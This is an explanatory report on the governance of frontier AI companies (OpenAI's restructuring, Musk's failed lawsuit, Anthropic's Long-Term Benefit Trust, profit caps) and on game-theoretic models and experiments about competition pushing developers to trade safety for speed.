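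Investors got most of the financial terms they wanted. OpenAI announced that every owner now held ordinary shares that grow in value with the company. Critics who had signed the April letter complained that OpenAI had not disclosed what had happened to the caps on investors' profits, but at least one news outlet reported that the caps were gone. When the restructuring closed, the foundation owned about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%. Employees and other investors owned the rest, so most of the company belonged to investors and employees with an uncapped interest in its profits.

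### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, also tried to stop the change in court. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a business behind his back. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he asked the court to undo the reorganisation, remove both men, and make OpenAI and Microsoft give up as much as $180 billion.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury in Oakland took less than two hours to reject Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jurors found he had sued after a three-year deadline, and did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

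The two sides had disagreed about when the limitations period began. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* reports that Musk dated the breach to Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which he said had removed the profit caps. OpenAI replied that it had set up its for-profit arm in 2019 and that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017. OpenAI's website still described the caps in August 2024, which is hard to reconcile with Musk's account of them.

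Daily Journal wrote that the jury also found in Microsoft's favour, whereas Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* says that the jurors never needed to reach that question. Musk vowed to appeal, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Fortune reports that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because the dispute over timing was one of fact.

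The case shows how hard it is for a private person to enforce a charity's mission. Under Delaware law, donors generally cannot sue directors for neglecting it. Musk got to trial with a different claim, that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, but lost because he filed too late. He was a competitor, which gave him the money and the motive to sue but made it easy to doubt his concern for the public. The attorneys general, who face no such doubt, had already accepted OpenAI's new structure.

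### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders kept their company for-profit and gave an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a growing say over its board. The trust holds a special class of shares that carries votes but almost no financial value. Under the company's 2024 charter, the trust would gain the right to elect three of five directors eight months after Anthropic had raised $6 billion, or in May 2027 if that came sooner. According to the Harvard chapter's calculation, the trust gained this right by 2025 at the latest. The trust also has a say over certain actions that would significantly change the company.

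The trustees are not allowed to have a financial interest in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, although Anthropic picked the first five. Two of those five had left by early 2025 and had not been replaced. Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, joined in June 2025, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, joined in January 2026.

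The trust's best documented decisions are its appointments of directors, including Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Both have run large technology companies, but their appointments do not show whether they would stop a profitable release that their colleagues wanted.

Anthropic's trustees cannot halt a release themselves, as OpenAI's safety committee can. They would have to persuade or replace the directors, which would be slow with a launch a week away. If the new directors then dismissed the chief executive, they would face the same problem as OpenAI's board in 2023. Staff could threaten to leave, and Amazon and Google would still control much of the computing power the company needs.

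In the design Anthropic published in 2023, a sufficiently large majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The company's advisers described this as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong, but it also means trustees have to consider how far they can go before shareholders unite against them. Anthropic has not published the trust agreement, so outsiders cannot check how large the majority must be.

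It is also unclear who would act if the trustees neglected their job. An ordinary trust has beneficiaries who can sue, but this one serves a purpose instead of named people. According to Anthropic's legal advisers, only the company and large, long-standing groups of shareholders can sue the trustees. The Harvard chapter notes that shareholders might sue a trustee who damaged the company but would be very unlikely to sue one who let it take profitable risks.

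Experience elsewhere gives some grounds for hope. In several European countries, foundations control large companies, such as the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk. According to research cited in the Harvard chapter, such companies are reasonably profitable and can resist short-term pressure. They do best when the foundation's directors think of themselves as owners. The chapter expresses doubt that trustees with one-year terms will come to see themselves as owners, though they can serve several terms in a row.

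Weiss adds that disinterested people do not necessarily make better decisions. Founders who have worked on a model for years know much more about it than trustees or outside directors, who depend on what the founders tell them. Outsiders may block a safe product because they suspect that money has biased a founder's judgement, or miss a danger because they trust the founder too much. They are most useful where the technology is easy to understand but its effects on society are not, whereas with frontier models both are hard to understand.

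### How a profit cap can discourage safety work

Weiss shows that OpenAI's other safeguard, the cap on profits, can make owners more eager to trade safety for money, though it was meant to make them less so. In his example, two people each own half of a company worth $100 million. Managers propose a safety feature that is equally likely to raise the company's value to $120 million, perhaps by preventing lawsuits, or lower it to $90 million by costing more than it saves. On average, the company gains $5 million.

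An owner with no cap would end up with $60 million or $45 million. The average is $52.5 million, which is $2.5 million more than her stake is worth now, so she supports the feature. The other owner, whose payout is capped at $50 million, would end up with $50 million or $45 million, an average of $47.5 million. He expects to lose $2.5 million, so he opposes the feature unless he cares enough about the public to accept the loss.

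The result depends on the feature being a gamble. Much safety work is more like insurance, where the company pays a small, certain cost to avoid a large loss. Suppose the same company has a 90% chance of being worth $110 million and a 10% chance of an accident that reduces its value to $10 million, so it is still worth $100 million on average. A precaution that prevents the accident would leave it worth a certain $105 million. The table compares each kind of owner's expected gain.

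| Cap on the owner's half | Weiss's safety feature | Precaution that prevents the accident |
|---|---|---|
| None | +$2.5 million | +$2.5 million |
| $50 million | −$2.5 million | +$4.5 million |
| $5 million | 0 | 0 |

The owner with the $50 million cap now has the most to gain from safety. He would not share in any profit above the cap, but he would bear his part of the loss from an accident. The same reasoning would make him oppose a risky early launch. A moderate cap therefore discourages gambles of all kinds, and its effect on safety depends on which gambles the company faces. With a very low cap, the owner has no financial interest either way, so even a slight concern for the public would determine his choice. Weiss also considers a cap of $500 million, which would change nothing because the owner would never reach it.

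OpenAI's profit caps may have been too high to matter. According to the Harvard chapter, Microsoft's cap would have been $1.3 trillion if it had been allowed to earn 100 times its $13 billion investment. But investors pressed OpenAI to remove the caps, which suggests they thought they might reach them.

Caps also don't limit other ways of profiting. Microsoft could earn money by selling computing power to OpenAI and use OpenAI's models in its own products. Corporate investors often have strategic goals like these. Weiss cites a survey of 79 corporate investment units in which only 11% put financial returns ahead of strategic goals. In 2023, almost 90% of the money invested in generative AI startups came from deals that included corporate investors.

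Companies could instead tie employees' pay to safety. The Harvard chapter suggests giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals over about three years, and fewer if accidents happen. Someone would have to measure safety, and a board that had drifted from the company's mission might set easy goals. Executives at other companies almost always meet the environmental and social targets that their pay depends on. Three years is also too short for research whose dangers might appear a decade later, but few people would accept a job if they had to wait ten years for their shares.

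Another proposal is to borrow from investors who share the mission and use the cash to pay staff and suppliers. One type of loan is forgiven if the company meets its social goals. Another carries low interest but gives lenders shares if the founders abandon the mission, which would reduce everyone else's stake. Both would make it expensive for the owners to stray from the mission. But few lenders would accept such terms, and frontier developers need far more money than those few could provide.

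### Whether only profit-maximisers can stay at the frontier

Some critics argue that a developer's legal structure hardly matters because the developer needs outside money. Training the most capable models takes enormous computing power, which only large technology companies and a few very rich investors can finance. In the critics' view, these funders will not spend billions of dollars on a model the developer might refuse to release, so a company that gives up profit for safety will lose its funding and a less scrupulous company will take its place. On this view, OpenAI's and Anthropic's structures have lasted only because they have not yet cost anyone much money.

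OpenAI's history fits this argument well. It added a for-profit arm when donations ran short, reinstated Altman when its staff and supplier threatened to leave, and lifted its profit caps when investors demanded it. Anthropic kept its trust but in 2026 loosened its commitment to pause development. The argument is hard to test, though, because a critic can explain any precaution a leading company takes as good for business and any it drops as too expensive.

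It also understates the difference between earning enough to keep investors and earning as much as possible. In the invented case, the developer loses $5 million by running the tests. Anthropic had revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and no investor would abandon it over such a sum. The critics are probably right about much larger sacrifices, such as holding back a leading model for six months while competitors release theirs, but most anticipatory safety work costs much less.

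Defenders of the companies reply that a reputation for safety attracts staff and customers. Anthropic's early fundraising supports them to some extent. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder well known for his concern about AI risk, led its first large round in 2021, which raised $124 million when the typical company at that stage raised $11 million. But Anthropic has since committed to spending about $895 billion, far more than sympathetic individuals could provide. A company also gains a reputation only from safety work that customers and recruits can see. Where that work is profitable, a company that cares only about profit would do it too, so the argument doesn't apply to precautions that lose money.

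Founders give companies more freedom to resist investor pressure than critics acknowledge. Investors compete to back the most sought-after founders and will accept unusual terms from them, as they did at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's founders and trust together can still outvote its public shareholders, so they could give up a good deal of profit before anyone could remove them. Whether they would do so depends on their character, which the law cannot guarantee. Altman's value to OpenAI gave him similar freedom in 2023, and he used it to defeat the board that was supposed to supervise him.

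Unlike reputation or founders, regulators can set conditions that bind a company even after its leaders change their minds. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that a committee of its board could delay releases, and the attorneys general made that arrangement binding a year later. They had the power to do this only because OpenAI began as a charity. Anthropic did not, so no attorney general has the same power over it. Weiss cites research suggesting that states often supervise charities weakly for lack of money and staff, so even OpenAI's conditions may go unenforced.

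The Harvard chapter concludes that if the public considers AI a serious threat, it should not leave the problem to companies' private arrangements. A law covering every frontier developer would also weaken the critics' argument, because a company that paid for the required precautions would no longer fall behind rivals that skipped them.

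## How competition changes the choice between speed and safety

When a company postpones a release to finish its tests, rivals can use the time to overtake it. The rivals face the same decision, so each company's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. Economists study such situations with game theory and usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no company would gain by changing only its own. In a race to the bottom, each company cuts back on safety because its rivals do, and all of them end up worse off.

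Researchers have built several models of when competition would lead AI developers to reduce safety. The models use invented or assumed numbers, so researchers can use them to explain how this might happen but not to measure how much competition reduces safety.

### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Chance determines each team's capability. The team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so

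score = capability − safety

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster, which hurts every team equally.

A team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards rivals. At e = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins.

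Suppose team A has a capability of 0.7, team B has 0.5, both know this, and e = 1. If both chose complete safety, A would win without a disaster. But B could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.8. A would then cut its own safety just enough to retake the lead, B would cut again, and so on until B's safety reached zero. A would then win with a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster.

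With less enmity, the cuts stop earlier. To overtake A, B has to choose a safety level at least 0.2 below A's, because that is the gap in capability. If A's safety is 0.4, B can win with a safety of just under 0.2, which is worth about 0.2 to it. At e = 0.5, B also gets 0.2 by letting A win (half of 0.4), so it has no reason to overtake. In general,

leader's safety = capability gap ÷ e

up to a maximum of 1. At e = 0.2, A could be completely safe and still win.

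Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens when teams know less. They assumed that each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. If no team knows any capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of µ ÷ (e × n), or complete safety if that exceeds 1. At µ ÷ (e × n), the benefit of cutting safety slightly for a better chance of winning exactly offsets the extra risk of disaster. The table applies their formulas with µ = 1.

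| Teams and enmity | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity between them increase the danger. A higher µ reduces it, because winning then depends more on being good at building AI than on skipping precautions. However, when µ is high and teams know only their own capability, adding teams makes the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

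In every row, the race is more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. Two teams with moderate enmity would be completely safe if they knew nothing, but a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks. AI developers now publish test scores and can try each other's released models, so their situation is probably closer to the last column than it was in 2013.

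In this model, a team chooses its safety level once and cannot react to what its rivals do next. Allowing teams to react, as real developers can, changes the conclusion about information.

### What makes cooperation easier

Companies face a collective action problem when they would all prefer less risk but each has a reason to hurry. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written by three people who then worked at OpenAI, identifies five conditions that make this problem easier to solve. Companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other, gain a lot if everyone is careful, and lose a lot if nobody is. It also helps if a company loses little by being careful alone and gains little by taking advantage of a careful rival.

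In a hypothetical example of how these conditions interact, two companies each decide whether to test a model for another month or release it immediately. The table shows one company's profit.

| | Rival tests | Rival releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | $100 million | $40 million |
| Company releases at once | $130 million | $70 million |

A company earns $30 million more by releasing at once than by testing first, whatever its rival does. Both companies therefore release at once and earn $70 million each, although each would have earned $100 million if both had tested. Trust doesn't help, because even a company that is certain its rival will test earns more by releasing at once.

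Now suppose that customers avoid a company that rushes while its rival tests, so that it earns only $90 million instead of $130 million. If the rival tests, the company now earns $10 million more by testing than by rushing. If the rival rushes, it earns $30 million less by testing. Testing is therefore the better choice only if the company is at least 75% confident that its rival will test too. If a company that tested while its rival rushed earned $60 million instead of $40 million, 50% confidence would be enough. This confidence didn't matter in the original example, because rushing earned more whatever the rival did.

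Askell and colleagues suggested four ways to improve the conditions: correcting misconceptions about AI development, working together on shared research problems, opening more of the work to oversight, and rewarding companies that follow safety standards. Their analysis assumed that companies care only about profit, which they considered a worst case rather than a realistic description. They warned that treating companies as if they care only about profit can lead them to behave that way.

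### Dividing the same resources among more firms

A firm has to divide its computing power and staff between speed and safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model this choice in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more of them into speed and less into safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

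Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win, as quoted by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the researchers work.

Suppose that winning the race to AGI safely is worth $100 billion to a firm, a catastrophe would cost it $200 billion, and there is a 40% chance of catastrophe whoever wins. Winning then has an expected value of 0.6 × $100 billion − 0.4 × $200 billion, or −$20 billion, so the firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, the firm does better by joining the race, because staying out has an expected value of −$80 billion, while competing with an even chance of winning has an expected value of −$50 billion.

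Competition may explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while investing billions in it. It also gives them a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that slows every company spares them the choice between falling behind and cutting back on safety.

When each firm gets more resources, AGI always arrives sooner, but the effect on the risk of disaster depends on the number of firms. If there are few, the risk can fall because they spend part of the extra resources on safety. Above the critical number of firms, the risk rises. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with only two or three developers.

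### Releasing too early, or waiting for a rival to go first

Competition can also make firms too slow to release a product. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can release a product now or test it for one period first. A firm that releases an unsafe product pays for part of the harm and withdraws the product. A firm that releases a safe product before its rival keeps more than half of the market afterwards.

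Suppose two firms are each deciding whether to release a product now or test it first. A safe product earns $100 million per period for a firm with the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs the firm $500 million. Each product has a 20% chance of being unsafe, and testing would reveal this for certain. Releasing now means an expected loss of $20 million (0.8 × $100 million − 0.2 × $500 million), so the two firms would make more money between them if both waited for test results.

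But a firm that goes first takes customers from its rival in the second period if both products are safe. The chance that both are safe is 72% if the firms use fairly similar technology. If going first gives a firm 80% of the market instead of half, the expected gain is 0.72 × 30% × $100 million, or $21.6 million.

| Later market share of the firm that goes first | Expected gain from going first | What the firms do |
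|---|---|---|
| 80% | $21.6 million | Both release now |
| 70% | $14.4 million | Both release now, or both wait |
| 60% | $7.2 million | Both wait |

At a 70% share, a firm that released early alone would lose more than it gained. But if both release early, they split the market and the expected loss, so each expects to lose only $10 million, less than the $14.4 million at stake. Each firm then releases early only because it expects the other to, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by the fear of missing out. Both kinds of race become more likely as the firms' technologies become more alike, because similarity makes it more likely that both products are safe and the firms will have to compete later.

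A firm may instead wait for its rival to release first when it can learn from the result. Suppose two firms' products are so similar that either both are safe or neither is, tests catch only half of the unsafe ones, and the firm that releases first keeps 60% of the market. If the rival releases now, a firm expects to earn $30 million by also releasing now and $32 million by waiting. If the rival waits, the firm expects $28 million from releasing and only $2.5 million from waiting. One firm therefore takes the risk of releasing first, and the other waits to see whether the product is safe.

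In other cases neither firm wants to go first, although together they would earn more by releasing their products and learning from the result. This hesitation costs the firms money but may benefit everyone else. When an unsafe product would greatly harm society, it is generally best for neither firm to release its product in the first period.

### When two firms can hold each other back

Firms that can see and respond to each other's moves may restrain each other without any law. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies when this would work. The paper appeared in September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development.

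In this model, two firms each choose a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. A safety threshold rises at a steady speed g, between 0 and 1, as safety research progresses. Nobody is at risk while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster, given that none has occurred yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

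Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit at rate α, and each unit of its rival's lowers it at the smaller rate β. If both firms race, their profits grow at α − β. If both pace themselves, staying exactly at the threshold, profits grow at g(α − β). The firms discount future profits at rate r. Starting at the threshold with a profit of 1 per unit of time, the two paths are worth

pacing: 1 ÷ [r − g(α − β)]

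racing: 1 ÷ [r − (α − β) + λ]

where λ is the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard rate that would reduce the value of racing by as much as the actual hazard, which may rise as the firms get further above the threshold. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if the expression in its brackets is no larger:

r − g(α − β) ≤ r − (α − β) + λ

which simplifies to

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by pacing. With g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.2, it is 0.1 per unit of time. If the unit is a year, the firms prefer pacing once racing carries a hazard of at least 10% a year, which is roughly a 9.5% chance of disaster within a year. At a discount rate of 0.3, pacing is worth 5, while racing is worth about 6.7 if the effective hazard is 0.05 and 4 if it is 0.15.

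This condition compares both firms pacing with both racing, but a firm controls only its own speed. If both firms slow down, each loses (1 − g)(α − β) in growth, because its rival's slowdown partly offsets its own. If a firm slows down alone, it loses (1 − g)α. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, this second loss is 0.25, which creates three regions.

| Effective hazard | Equilibria | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing | Either firm would gain by racing, whatever its rival did |
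| 0.1 to 0.25 | Both racing and pacing | Both firms prefer pacing, but neither wants to slow down while the other races |
| Above 0.25 | Pacing, but not constant racing | A firm in the lead gains by slowing down even if its rival keeps racing |

In the middle region, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. They can get stuck in a race that both would like to end. They can also deter each other from racing if each firm paces as long as the other does and threatens to race forever if the other ever starts.

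Faster safety research lets pacing last under a wider range of conditions, because firms give up less growth by staying at the threshold. Patient investors can also help if the hazard rises as a race goes on, because they give more weight to the later danger. However, if safety research has already fallen far behind, firms would have to give up too much growth while waiting for it to catch up, so they race on even under conditions where pacing could otherwise last.

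Fudenberg and Koh count only the profits the firms would lose in a disaster. In this example, two firms that faced a 5% annual risk of losing everything would still race, even if the disaster also killed thousands of people. If the firms took some of that harm into account, they would pace at lower levels of risk.

### Why hidden capabilities make restraint harder

A firm can't retaliate against a rival that starts racing until it finds out. Developers often use new models internally for some time before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh also considered a version in which a model stays hidden for a fixed period. A firm that secretly races during this period builds a lead that its rival can then stop from growing but cannot undo.

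The longest delay the firms can tolerate depends on the hazard. Suppose the hazard is constant above the threshold and the other numbers are unchanged. At a hazard of 0.12 a year, joint pacing lasts only if models stay hidden for no more than about 8 months. At 0.15, the limit rises to about 22 months because a firm racing in secret is more likely to suffer a disaster before it can benefit from its lead. Below 0.1, joint pacing fails however short the delay, and at 0.25 or above it can survive any delay.

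An outside evaluator who works inside a company and reports on its unreleased models would shorten the delay. Openness makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because racing remains an equilibrium no matter how short the delay is.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowledge makes a race more dangerous. In their model, teams choose only once, so they can use the information only to decide how much risk to take. When firms can respond to each other, they can also use it to check whether a rival is keeping an agreement. Publishing capabilities is therefore more likely to help if firms have already agreed on some restraint; otherwise, they may mainly learn how close their rivals are.

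### The contest for the prize and the shared hazard

Labs may race because each wants to beat the others, or because each ignores much of the danger it creates. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate these two forces. The first is a contest in which a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize at the others' expense. The second, the shared hazard, is an externality, because each lab's speed endangers all the labs but the lab considers only the danger to its own stake.

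The model covers a "takeoff" period that begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to use to make its AI systems more capable. Slower progress gives safety research more time.

| Three labs | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 18 months | 75% |
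| Shared hazard but no contest | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff | 69 months | 6% |

The labs stop slowing down when another month of delay no longer reduces the danger enough to justify it. Under the common rule, a month's delay is justified if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, which matches the cost of receiving the profits a month later. A lab acting alone counts only a third of the hazard it adds, so it requires a reduction three times as large, or 0.75 points. The chance of winning the prize raises this threshold by another 7.5 points, to about 8.3.

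How much of the problem the contest accounts for depends on whether it is removed before or after the other force, each lab's neglect of some of the hazard that its own research adds. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. If each lab first had to count all of the hazard it adds, the risk would fall from 75% to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards would close only 39% of the original gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger gives the prize three times as much weight relative to that danger, so removing either force also weakens the other.

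| Chance of catastrophe when racing | Contest's share of the gap if removed first | If removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

If racing carries a 25% risk, the shared hazard explains slightly more of the gap than the contest, on average.

One lab achieves little by slowing down alone. If it cuts capability research to the tiny share of computing power that the common rule would allow, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction the common rule would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a firm that credibly commits to caution, because its rivals slow down in response. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too if the prize is large compared with what they would keep anyway, and by speeding up if it is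 small.

The number of labs has a large effect. Two labs would take about 28 months, with a 53% risk, and four about 15 months, with an 81% risk. These figures assume that an extra lab adds no hazard of its own. If it does, individual labs may race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

If every lab published its capability research immediately, labs would voluntarily slow to the pace a common rule would set, because no lab could get ahead and each lab's research would affect all labs equally. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can use what they publish. The model also covers only loss of control over AI, so it leaves out the risk that criminals might misuse published research.

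All these figures describe a scenario. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research, then set the strength of the contest so that the model reproduced that share. The results show how strong the contest would have to be if labs raced that fast, but they cannot confirm that it is that strong in reality.

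If the takeoff takes less than about 13 months, or if racing carries a risk below about 12%, no contest is strong enough to make the assumed speed an equilibrium. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median risk estimates of 5% to 10%, although those estimates do not assume a takeoff at full speed.

### When safety does not slow a firm down

The race to the bottom depends on precautions slowing teams down. In the example with teams A and B, if complete safety slowed a team down only a quarter as much, B would have to choose a safety level 0.8 below A's to overtake it, instead of 0.2 below. Even at maximum enmity, A could keep a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to 20%. If precautions helped a team to win, every team would choose complete safety and competition would make AI safer.

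Some precautions help companies win customers. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that competition can bring some safety improvements. Customers complain when models are unreliable, and once one developer finds a fix, its rivals face pressure to match it. Competition, like pressure from investors, may therefore favour preventing the mistakes customers notice over running slow tests for rare disasters.

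Devoting more computing power to safety is also less effective if companies can still choose their speed. Gan calculated that if every lab raised the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the labs would respond by racing faster, and the risk would fall only from 75% to about 54%. If a common rule also limited their speed, the risk would fall to 4%. Gan therefore expects that the White House Accord of September 2026, which asks companies for safety audits, will not slow the race.

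### When arriving first is worth less

The first company to launch an AI product does not necessarily win the market. Askell and colleagues point out that later entrants can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait until regulations are clear. Choi and colleagues, however, expect the first AI firm to have an advantage because it collects user data, can use its own models to develop better ones, and keeps customers who find it hard to switch. They acknowledge that the strength of these advantages varies by application.

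If going first brought no lasting advantage, neither firm in the testing example would release early. In Gan's model, halving the strength of the contest lengthens the takeoff from 18 to 29 months and lowers the risk from 75% to 49%. Even with the contest removed, the risk is twice as high as under the common rule, because each lab still ignores the danger to the others.

Companies may also compete continually to stay ahead instead of racing to a single breakthrough. Askell and colleagues think companies would still have a reason to hurry, especially if they were closely matched, but a company with a large lead has less reason to trade safety for speed.

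Firms could also agree in advance to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such an agreement to the race between teams. The winner pledges part of any enormous profit to good causes, which the losers value too. Suppose the winner gives away half, and every team values donated money 80% as much as money it keeps. The winner then gets 0.9 instead of 1, and the loser gets 0.4 instead of nothing. Team A can raise its safety level from 0.2 to 0.36, so the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 64%. The agreement works only if the firms believe the winner will pay, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with such powerful technology might be able to disrupt any lawsuit against it.

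### When firms escape the cost of a disaster

Most of these models assume that a disaster is at least as bad for the developers as losing their business, but many real harms would leave the developer intact. Suppose that racing carries a 15% annual hazard of a serious accident, but only one accident in three would end the firms' profits and the rest would cost them nothing. The effective hazard in Fudenberg and Koh's model is then 5%. With the numbers used earlier, pacing can last at a hazard of 15%, but at 5% the firms race, even though the danger to the public is the same.

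Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, reaches a similar conclusion from a model in which firms can benefit from waiting before they commit to a risky technology. Competition destroys that benefit unless firms would bear enough of the losses from ruin themselves. Tan calculates the minimum liability that would restore the benefit of waiting.

The effect of a possible loss also depends on whether the firm can avoid it by being careful. In the AGI example, the firm would lose $200 billion in a catastrophe whether the firm or a rival caused it, so it doesn't stay out to avoid that loss. Liability is different because it falls on the company that caused the harm.

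Even then, competition raises the amount of liability needed. In the testing example, a firm without rivals would wait for the test results once an unsafe product would cost it more than $400 million. With a rival, and 80% of the market going to whoever is first, that cost would have to reach about $510 million before either firm was willing to wait, and about $620 million before both could be relied on to wait.

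## Evidence on whether competition reduces safety work

The race models assume that developers cut safety when a rival gets close. Researchers have tested this assumption on people in an artificial race, and economists have measured how competition affects quality in industries that keep better records than AI developers do. The evidence on AI developers comes from their written policies, their actions after a series of incidents in 2026, and journalists' reports. Nobody has measured how much more safety work a developer would do if it had fewer rivals.

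### People in an artificial race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them. Each person played a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and neither player knew when it would end.

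Players also earned points in each round. The table shows one player's points.

| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The player who had gone furthest by the end won another 100 points, and players who tied got 50 each. But a winner who had taken risks could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on her group, if she had chosen unsafe development every time, and half that if she had chosen it half the time.

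Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance. They expected people to make fewer unsafe choices when the maximum risk was 90% instead of 60%, and they expected people's appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, to predict their choices. The results supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group later, and the final analysis covered 338 participants.

The rules of the game may explain why the higher risk did not deter people. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays safe. A player who does the same ends up with 59 points. A single unsafe choice would win her the whole prize, but with a maximum risk of 90%, it also carries a 10% chance of losing everything. She still expects about 99 points, or about 103 if the maximum is 60%. Both groups therefore have a strong and almost equal incentive to make one unsafe choice.

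After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the 2,888 choices people made after the first round. They found that people often followed their rivals. When two players were level and one had just played safe, her odds of switching to unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if her rival had just chosen unsafe development. People who chose unsafe development in the first round also tended to choose it more often later.

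The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers excluded first-round choices. When a player had just chosen unsafe development against a safe rival, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The researchers did not predict these patterns, so another experiment would have to confirm them.

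The game also gave players who were behind an unusual reason to choose unsafe development. Setbacks affected only players who won or tied, so someone who expected to lose could collect the extra points for unsafe development at no risk. Outside the game, a company that is losing a race can still face lawsuits over a dangerous product.

Fernández Domingos and Han ran a computer simulation of the game in which players imitated whichever strategies earned the most. The most successful strategy was to start with an unsafe choice and then copy the rival when the maximum risk was 60%, and to start with a safe choice and then copy the rival when it was 90%. However, the researchers had to assume that people often choose more or less at random for the simulation to match what the participants did.

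The experiment shows that people can copy a rival's risky behaviour even when they might suffer the consequences themselves. It cannot show how much competition reduces safety, because every participant had a rival. No participant's choice hurt an outsider, so the game also leaves out the main reason to expect AI firms to do too little safety work. The participants were members of the public playing for a few minutes, whereas executives have months to decide and must answer to boards, staff and regulators.

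### Competition and quality in other industries

Studies of real markets and professions have found that competition can either lower or raise quality.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 inspection stations in New York State. Stations with more competitors nearby passed more cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. Drivers want to pass and can switch stations if they fail, so a strict station loses business, while most of the extra pollution from lenient testing harms other people.

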